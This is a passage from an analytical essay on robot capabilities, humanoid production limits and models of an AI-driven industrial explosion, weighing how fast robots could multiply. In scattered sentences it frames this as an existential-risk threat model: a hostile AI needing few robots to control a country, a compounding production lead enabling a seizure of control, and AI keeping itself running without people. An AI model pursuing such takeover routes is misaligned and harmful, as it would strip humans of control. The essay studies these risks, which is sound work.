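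The planning layer matters because a model that controls a robot's movements well may still be poor at interpreting instructions. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports real-robot tests of π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. The model put a named object, such as an eggplant, in the right place in 19 of 20 attempts. When the instruction identified the object indirectly, for instance as an ingredient of ratatouille, it failed all 20 times. A system with a planning layer succeeded every time.

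A newer approach gives a general-purpose language model direct control of the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* (Phillip Isola, 2026) compares such an AI to a puppeteer. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system. The AI finds the same point on an object in images from several cameras, calculates the point's position in space, and sends a command to move the gripper there. It then uses new images and the measured distance between the gripper and its target to decide what to do next.

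### How robots learn

Much robot training starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the images and movements. A neural network then learns to predict what the operator would do. For *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 18 real tasks, about 18 hours of data in all. A robot trained this way improves only as fast as people record more demonstrations.

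Video of people doing chores is easier to collect because it needs no robot. Brooks cites a report that Tesla had workers wear rigs with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. A robot could keep learning from new videos with little help, but someone has to do the chores on camera, and video shows how hands move without recording how hard they press.

In simulation, a robot can practise thousands of times at once without breaking anything. Software can also create demonstrations by itself. Chen and colleagues did this for some tasks by chaining ready-made skills such as grasping and inserting. More computing power can therefore provide more practice, which is closer to self-improvement. However, people still build the simulated scenes and define success, and simulators only roughly reproduce what happens when objects touch.

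Reinforcement learning comes closest to self-improvement, because the robot learns from its own attempts and repeats what worked. Physical Intelligence used it to train specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The company then trained a general model, π0.7, on data that included the specialists' attempts. Each attempt was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from bad work without copying it. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 roughly matched the specialists, and folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did. A version trained without data from earlier robots' attempts did worse.

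One generation of robots therefore helped make the next one better. But people rated the quality of the attempts, marked the mistakes, sometimes took over mid-task and decided what the robots should practise. Practice in the real world also takes time, so the speed of this kind of learning depends partly on how many robots there are. A thousand attempts at a one-minute task would keep one robot busy for almost 17 hours, while a hundred robots could finish them in ten minutes.

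Other systems leave the robot model unchanged and improve the software that directs it. The system in *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) succeeded on 71% of simulated tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, compared with 40% for the best alternative. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), AI agents refined a shared library of skills as they gained experience. An agent using OpenAI's Astra model raised its success on simple kitchen tasks from 27.5% to 47.5%. But on one set of multi-step tasks, no agent ended above 15%, and on another set, an agent using Google's Gemini got slightly worse. These results don't show that an improved robot learns faster than its predecessor, which an accelerating loop would require.

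### Copying skills and writing robot software

Each human apprentice has to learn a trade separately, but a robot's skills are stored in files. Once one robot has learned to fold a shirt, its owner can copy the skill to every identical robot overnight. Copying to a different body is harder but sometimes works. Physical Intelligence had no laundry data from a robot with longer, heavier arms, yet when its π0.7 model controlled that robot, it folded T-shirts about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts.

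The puppeteer approach could spread skills even faster, because the AI runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to one type of machine. Isola points out that a software update could give an AI control of a device that has no intelligence today, and warns that hackers could exploit the same connection. An error in the shared model would spread as widely as a new skill.

Small differences between machines limit copying from one to another. When Yuan and colleagues withheld information about the cameras' exact positions and optics, GPT-6 Astra's score on a set of simulated tasks fell from 55 to 31 out of 100. If a fleet's cameras were knocked out of place, people or software would have to recalibrate them.

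AI also writes robot software. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities had GPT-4 write the scoring rules that guide reinforcement learning. On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, robots trained with its rules performed better than robots trained with rules written by human experts. The agents that Yuan and colleagues tested write code for geometry calculations while they work. Several earlier models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made errors in 47% to 82% of these calculations, while GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in 0.7%.

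General progress in AI carries over to robots. On the same simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, 38%, although nobody had trained either model on those tasks. Robots still lag behind software, as Prokopenko and Budden observed, but better language models now narrow the gap.

AI has done less to design robot bodies. In 2023, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that an algorithm had designed a small walking robot from scratch in 26 seconds on a laptop. People then moulded it in silicone and pumped air through it to make it walk. It had no hands and did no useful work. Such methods could speed up the search for better shapes, but a humanoid also needs motors, gears and sensors that survive years of use, and those take time to build and test.

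### Success on unfamiliar and precise tasks

RoboDojo offers some of the best independent measurements of what robots can do. In it, Chen and colleagues tested ten robot models on 18 real tasks with two-armed robots. People returned the objects to their starting positions before each attempt, and three evaluators scored the results without knowing which model they were watching. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts. It stacked bowls 60% of the time but never inserted a charger. Experts controlling the same robots remotely succeeded in every attempt.

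Chen and colleagues also created 42 simulated tasks, and Yuan and colleagues later tested language models on them. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Controller | Varied scenes | Precision | Many steps | Memory | New instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
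| GPT-6 Astra as puppeteer | 31.9 | 20.8 | 39.6 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Expert teleoperators | 87.8 | 64.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 79.8 | 76.0 |

GPT-6 Astra outperforms the specialised robot models mostly in memory and understanding. Its lead in precision is tiny, and people are still far more precise. The comparison also favours Astra somewhat, because Yuan and colleagues clarified some ambiguous instructions and allowed up to three hours for each attempt. Astra scored higher than people on memory, but with only six attempts per task, the difference could be due to chance.

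Yuan and colleagues scored Astra at 80.5 out of 100 on their own set of 19 real tabletop tasks. A version of π0.5 trained with ten hours of demonstrations per task scored 47.75, though it lacked the depth cameras that Astra used. Astra earned only 8 of 20 points on the least familiar tasks.

Results on unfamiliar tasks vary so much because "unfamiliar" can mean many things. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a robot succeeded in 65% of its attempts at two new real-world tasks. But in *MESA* (2026), π0.5 and two related models each completed under 2% of subtasks in a simulated setting they had not been trained on. Even modest changes can make a model fail. One of the leading models in RoboDojo scored 22 out of 100 in standard scenes, but less than 2 when Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects.

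Small failure rates compound over long jobs. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A language model's ability to detect a failed grasp and try again may therefore be as useful as a more reliable grip.

### Speed, battery life and breakdowns

Robots have become fast runners. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes a humanoid that finished a Beijing half marathon in April in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. It ran on a premapped course with help from a crew of handlers. In August, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, the faster in 9.39 seconds, and then crashed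 into a padded wall.

Careful work with objects is much slower. In *MESA*, GPT-6.1 Sol typically spent 13 times as long thinking as the simulated robot spent moving. A simulation can pause while the model thinks, but that delay would be too long for a real robot trying to catch a falling cup. Yuan and colleagues put the average cost of Astra at $21 per attempt, while a Qwen model cost about $1 and succeeded roughly half as often. Neither would suit jobs that need quick reactions, though faster models would help.

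Evidence on endurance is much weaker. Unitree advertises about two hours of battery life for its small G1 humanoid. Companies seldom publish how long their humanoids run between breakdowns, and benchmark tasks are too short to wear out a motor. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a hypothetical example of a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days.

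Breakdown rates would matter a great deal if a fleet of robots had to maintain itself. If every robot broke down once a week and each repair took another robot a full day, repairs would use up a seventh of the fleet's working time, not counting the time broken robots stood idle.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded iRobot, which put tens of millions of cleaning robots in homes. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. In his September 2025 essay, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades.

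He starts from the promise by makers of humanoids that their machines will be able to take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. To do that, the machines need hands about as good as a person's. Companies hope to achieve that dexterity with end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn raw inputs into finished outputs. The method worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language, and they expect it to work for hands.

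Brooks replies that the inputs in those cases weren't really raw. Speech systems receive sound that engineers have cut into short slices and split into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry. The networks that transformed image labelling detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text broken into words and parts of words, each represented by a long list of numbers. Engineers knew which information to keep because people had long known how to record sound, pictures and writing and send them over long distances, but no such tradition exists for touch.

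Yet hands depend on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb, and she drops matches and takes about four times as long.

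Video contains none of this information, and teleoperation records very little of it. Brooks therefore thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. They may also be teaching robots the wrong thing, because robots usually learn to choose their next action from what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

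The argument's historical examples show that well-chosen inputs helped, but not that learning would have failed without them. Later image models had much less built-in structure and did as well or better when trained on enough data, and some speech systems now learn directly from the sound wave. Brooks also concedes that language models succeeded without the experience of the physical world that most researchers had thought essential.

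The match experiment has a similar problem. The woman had learned to strike matches using touch and then suddenly lost that sense, whereas a robot could learn from the start to rely on other senses. One of the essay's readers made this point, and Brooks replied that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and couldn't do most factory work. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several unseen objects and pull out the right one, a task that cameras would also struggle with.

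### The humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, devised a direct test of Brooks's argument. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025) sets 15 household challenges that Holson thought would require new techniques, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Brooks cited the challenges in his essay as things that any eight-year-old can do and robots cannot.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's challenges within three months. The company's robots used a key, spread peanut butter, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and went through a self-closing door. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says the company completed 11 of the 15 challenges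 and explains how cameras could replace force sensors. A camera on the robot's wrist records the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer force from the images.

This result counts heavily against Brooks's claim that the missing touch data would keep robots from learning such tasks, since force turned out to be partly visible. However, the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and Holson warns that a different table, lighting or sock might make them fail. Besides the few hours of new data, the method relied on a great deal of earlier robot training. When Physical Intelligence tried it with a model that lacked this training, the model failed every task.

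Some of the remaining obstacles were physical. The company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a tool. According to GMT8 Press (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported in April that its robot had peeled an orange by hand.

Holson has since set harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including separating an egg yolk, hammering a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported in August that humanoids struggled with hammering. Even so, Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15.

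Brooks hasn't changed his mind. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he describes demonstrations in tidy, spacious film sets as "humanoid theater". He says nobody has shown a robot that can get around almost any ordinary home, with its stairs and clutter. His forecast for 2036 is about robots in actual use, so robots that succeed half the time in a laboratory don't refute it.

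Brooks also argues that walking humanoids are unsafe. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and when it stumbles its motors put a lot of energy into heavy metal legs. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. The risk of injury makes humanoids harder to sell for homes and hospitals, but it would not deter an AI or an owner that didn't care about injuring people.

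### Are bodies or software holding robots back?

Better AI could quickly improve existing robots if they are clumsy mainly because of their software, but if the main problem is their bodies, someone has to design and build better bodies first.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, leans toward the view that software is holding humanoid robots back more than hardware is. She compares them to self-driving cars, where she thinks the main obstacle was intelligence, not the vehicle. Damon Binder is more confident, arguing in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have long done skilled work through machines. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. Some amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder adds that robots might not need hands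 in factories designed for them, because tools could attach directly to their arms.

Lee thinks bodies are a serious obstacle for robots. Human hands combine fine control with dense touch sensing, and human bodies heal and keep working for decades. Starship's delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels and seemed to work well six years ago, but they still haven't spread everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and the cost of human help have held them back. Brooks writes that nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

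The measurements support Cotra and Binder on skill. Expert teleoperators succeeded every time, while π0.5 succeeded only 12.8% of the time with the same robots. In simulation, replacing π0.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 7% to 47% without changing the robot's body.

But Chen and colleagues trained the models on teleoperated demonstrations, so every task had to be one that a person could do with those arms. The perfect human score shows that the bodies were good enough for the chosen tasks, not for manual work in general. Binder's examples have a similar limit. Surgical robots do a narrow range of jobs and rely on human technicians, and a person with a split hook often has another hand and can feel the pull of the cable that works the hook.

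None of this answers Lee's point about durability. How much durability matters depends on the danger. A robot with a short battery life and fragile joints could still do serious harm in an afternoon, but robots that replaced the human workforce would have to last or be cheap to repair.

A better test of skill would let outsiders choose the tasks. Skilled teleoperators could attempt Holson's second set of challenges with today's humanoids. If they succeeded at a task the AI failed, the AI's software would be the likely cause of its failure. If they also failed after plenty of practice, the problem would probably be the robot's body or the lack of touch.

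## How fast could robots multiply?

The number of robots is growing slowly in most of industry and quickly in the small market for humanoids. Factories run by people could probably make a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Several estimates suggest that output could double about once a year if robots did all the work of making robots, including mining, construction and power generation, though no factory today comes close to working that way.

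Step 3 of the argument, in which the machines multiply, depends on this doubling time. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings. That would take 80 years at the current growth rate of industrial robots, but ten years if their number doubled annually.

### Robots in use today

Factories around the world had a record five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year. The world's factories still have only one robot for every 66 employees. South Korea, the country with the most robots per employee, has one for every nine.

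Humanoids are far rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many have been sold. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year before. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a lower count of 19,100 from another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000.

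Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the same five Chinese companies in the same order. The two largest, AgiBot and Unitree, account for most of the gap between their totals. Counterpoint counts 9,700 robots for AgiBot and more than 7,000 for Unitree, while Smart Analytics Global counts about 8,400 and 5,900, as TechNode (2026) reports.

The two firms differ more over what the robots do. Counterpoint Research counted over 60% in entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% in greeting or guiding customers, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses. But TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of the 19,100. The categories may partly overlap, since a robot that a shopping centre rents for a dance show could count as either entertainment or commerce. IDC (2026) supports Counterpoint's picture, reporting in April that over 85% of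 deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

If Counterpoint is right, only about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses. Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total above 38,000. Most of the quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Such sales show that companies can build humanoids in quantity, but not that the robots can replace workers.

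### How fast people could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI studied how quickly production could grow with ordinary engineers and factory workers in charge. They estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
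|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't expect that, because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Growth may already have slowed a little. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, but doubling every six months would quadruple them. The trend for quadrupeds is a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

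A breakthrough in robots' abilities could make demand for them jump. To see how industry might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. US output of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War reached American industry, and nearly tripled each year during the war. Soviet tank production went from growing by about a third a year to nearly doubling each year. But even with huge government spending, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

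In the most comparable cases, the emergency raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped robot output doubles every 10 months, which means it grows 2.3-fold in a year. If that multiple rose by a factor of 1.4, output would grow 3.2-fold a year and double every 7 months. If it rose by a factor of 2.2, output would grow about 5-fold a year and double every 5 months.

New factories take months or years to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months in China with unlimited money, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, the world would need factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Building them would take 40,000 construction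 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Those numbers are modest for the car industry, so labour would not be the main obstacle.

Denain and Rivière then imagined that demand soared at the end of 2027. The table shows the annual production rates they think the world could reach by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Near or beyond the likely limit |
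|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Forecasts that don't assume a sudden jump are lower. IDC expects about 510,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2030. The research firm Omdia forecasts that annual shipments of advanced robots could pass one million by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026).

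Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million humanoids a year would take a long time to replace them. Even if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, each year's production would replace only 40 million workers. But a hostile AI or a dictator might need far fewer than ten million robots to control a country.

### The gears that limit production

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong motion a joint needs.

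Denain and Rivière estimate that factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as hips. A fairly simple humanoid needs 6 of them, so the limit is

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

A different type of part, common in robot elbows, gives the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year, because the world makes about 2 million of these parts a year and each humanoid needs 4. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but only ten times the number Counterpoint expects for 2026. If output doubled every nine months from the 2026 level, it would reach the limit in about two and a half years.

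The calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, so the true limit today is lower. Better hands would lower it further because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Fingers also need much smaller reducers than existing suppliers mostly make.

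Reducers are much easier to make than chips. They need accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre, whereas chips need millionths, and they don't require clean rooms. Current plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A shortage of reducers could therefore delay growth in robot numbers by a few years, but it probably wouldn't keep robots rare.

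### What changes when robots build robots

In all of these projections, people decide how much to build and do most of the work. If robots could do the work, each new batch could help build more robots and the factories that make them, so production could keep speeding up. The very fast growth in physical production that could result is called an industrial explosion.

A single robot would almost certainly not build a copy of itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, expect a whole network of machines to do so collectively. Some would mine ore, some would make parts, and others would build the machines that make the parts. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages:

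1. AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them advice and coordinates their work.
2. Robots replace the workers, until factories can make more robots and more factories without human labour.
3. Very small machines do the building, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

The first stage would bring a large but limited gain in output. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI advice could double what the average manual worker produces, better management could triple what firms produce, and displaced office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to ten. A tenfold gain seems high, since the best firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and advice can't supply equipment. But even a smaller gain would let an AI expand industry considerably before it had good robots.

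They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. One is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about half as much value as its buildings and machines were worth, so it would need about two years to double them if it made nothing else. Nonstop operation and better management could shorten that to a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. Suppose a $100,000 humanoid works day and night, with twice the average worker's skill. It does $240,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, so new factories would make up much more of the total cost.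 Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would make planning and design cheap.

The methods agree, but both rely on today's US wages and prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note. They usually give a first doubling time of about a year, but once write that it would probably be "on the order of a few years". Either would be much faster than in the recent past, when the number of industrial robots took six years to double.

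### Binder's input-output model

Binder, who argued that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, has made a more detailed estimate using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US tables he uses cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow.

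If industry reinvests everything it makes, the calculation comes down to one equation:

*x* = *Ax* + (*g* + δ)*Bx*.

Here *x* is what the industries produce in a year. *A* is the goods they use up for each unit of output, such as the electricity used to make aluminium. *B* is the capital (machines, buildings and robots) they need for each unit of yearly output. Each year a share δ (delta) of the capital wears out, and *g* is the growth rate. Output goes to goods used up in production, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital.

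An invented economy with a single industry shows how the equation works. Each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of supplies, so *A* = 0.5. Producing a dollar's worth of goods each year takes 60 cents of capital, so *B* = 0.6 years. A tenth of the capital wears out each year, so δ = 0.1. For one dollar of output,

1 = 0.5 + (*g* + 0.1) × 0.6,

which gives *g* ≈ 0.73 a year. An economy growing continuously at that rate doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.95 years, or about 11 months.

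The doubling time is sensitive to the amount of capital needed for production. If *B* were twice as large, output would take 26 months to double. If people consumed half of what was left after supplies and replacements, it would take 23 months.

With hundreds of industries, *A* and *B* become large tables, and a computer finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. The full model also lets different goods wear out at different rates. The equation omits human labour because robots and computer chips, which industry can manufacture, replace workers. Today extra factories would stand idle for lack of workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

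Binder finds that a fully automated economy using existing US production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. His longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how much that rate depends on the assumptions. The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from the series' growth rates. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories run today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Factories never stop |
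|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industry pays for robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New machines and buildings take time to finish | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks robot factories would fall somewhere between the last two columns of the table. The headline doubling time of one year would therefore leave little output for consumption. In the August essay, he estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double in 20 months. But even the longest doubling time in the table, three years, is far shorter than the few decades that physical output now takes to double.

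The results aren't specific to the US economy. Using less detailed data and assuming free labour, Binder found doubling times between 1 and 1.8 years in most of 18 wealthy countries, with Germany the slowest. The results also don't depend much on robots being cheap. If robots cost $300,000 each instead of $30,000, and AI needed ten times as many chips, a US economy with today's working hours would still double in about two years. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with more than a third for construction and machinery combined.

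### Why the first doubling would be slower

Today's economy devotes too little of its output to machine tools to grow at such rates immediately. Machinery is about 1% of current US output, but would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Industry would first have to expand the sectors that make capital goods.

Binder estimates that this would take several years. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This roughly matches the upper end of Epoch AI's projections for factories run by people, which suggests self-replication would matter less for the first few million robots than for the hundreds of millions after them.

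Construction delays slow the later growth as well. A machine adds nothing to production until it is finished, and the faster the economy is growing, the more a delay reduces output. In the one-industry example, a six-month delay between making capital goods and using them would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 15, and a one-year delay would lengthen it to 19.

The slow start gives people some protection, because new mines, power plants and factories on that scale would be easy to notice. But compounding would also give an advantage to whoever started first. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's production, and physical production is the basis of military power. An owner who wanted to seize control could gain a decisive advantage well before robots outnumbered people.

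### Energy and materials

Metals appear to be a small obstacle. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, because miners would have to process poorer ore. Mining is such a small part of the economy that costlier metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most wiring and motors.

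Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. In Binder's model, switching to solar power lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, assuming factories run day and night with only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was not nearly enough storage for reliable power, and Binder agreed, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A solar-powered economy would therefore grow more slowly than estimated unless batteries became much cheaper or factories shut down at night.

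Chip production might be harder to expand than the tables suggest. Another reader argued that extra money might not speed up the building of leading-edge chip factories, because they are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that industry could start more factories earlier to make up for the wait. But he conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck by averaging chip-making with simpler manufacturing. The objection is strong because the model assumes each industry can expand in proportion to its spending, yet only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

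### What if some work resists automation?

The model assumes that machines can do every job in production. Economists broadly agree that this assumption matters greatly. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by letting machines replicate themselves, even if research were not automated. Economists disagree mostly about whether full automation will happen and what growth would look like until it does.

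Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, emphasise "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do and that hold back everything else. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines therefore help much less when people still have to do the same remaining tasks.

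Binder replies that workers who lose their jobs to robots could take over the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have worked out how to do the remaining tasks by then. But if people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

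This answer works well for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less well if the remaining tasks need rare skills, because a million unemployed drivers can't replace a few hundred experts in making chip machinery. Whether AI could keep itself running depends partly on how much of this knowledge it could acquire without the experts. The answer also assumes that the displaced workers would cooperate.

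Another objection is that nobody would buy so many goods. A reader of Binder's series asked who would want a new car every other day. Others answered that growth doesn't need consumers if the owners of the machines want more machines, for instance to win an arms race. Limited consumer demand might well slow an industrial explosion. But this is little reassurance about existential risk, because owners who would keep building without consumers are the most likely to be dangerous.

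Binder's analysis shows what automated industry could do, not what people will choose to build. A comment posted with an interview by Moorhouse (2026) criticises the analysis for this, because it shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections and similarly concluded that explosive growth seems plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Regulation and slow adoption could delay it.

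### Could robots double in weeks?

Several changes could push the doubling time well below a year, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that four to eight months is possible without any new technology. Factories without people would need no offices or canteens. Machines that wear out in a few years could be better investments than ones that last for 30, since most of a long-lasting machine's output would come after the economy had grown many times over. With cheap robot labour, industry could return to some methods from the 1940s, which used more workers but less machinery.

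Robots would probably also become cheaper as factories gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how costs have fallen in other industries and concluded that the robot population would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years if the doubling time stayed at one year.

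Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is much more speculative. They estimate the fastest possible doubling time by looking at how quickly organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build a modern economy. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that self-replicating machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

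These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they have a big advantage over robots because they eat sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made. Robots would need refined metals and chips. The animals also can't follow instructions to build other things, such as tractors. Extrapolating from cost trends is no more reliable. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolated up to the largest robot population they thought the sun could power on Earth, about 100 trillion humanoids. The estimated doubling times ranged from a few days to less than a second, and the fastest is impossible for machines that have to move materials around.

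An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks, then eventually build full-sized machines. Many industrial processes run five times as fast in a shop one-fifth the normal size, because tools and parts travel shorter distances. Some processes, including those that depend on heat spreading through a material, don't speed up in the same way. Nobody has built such a shop, so the estimate is a better reason to study small replicators than to believe they would work.

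An existential catastrophe doesn't require doubling times this short. An industry that doubled every two years would grow about 30-fold in a decade. If it started from a large base, that could be enough to replace most human labour.

### How far current factories do without people

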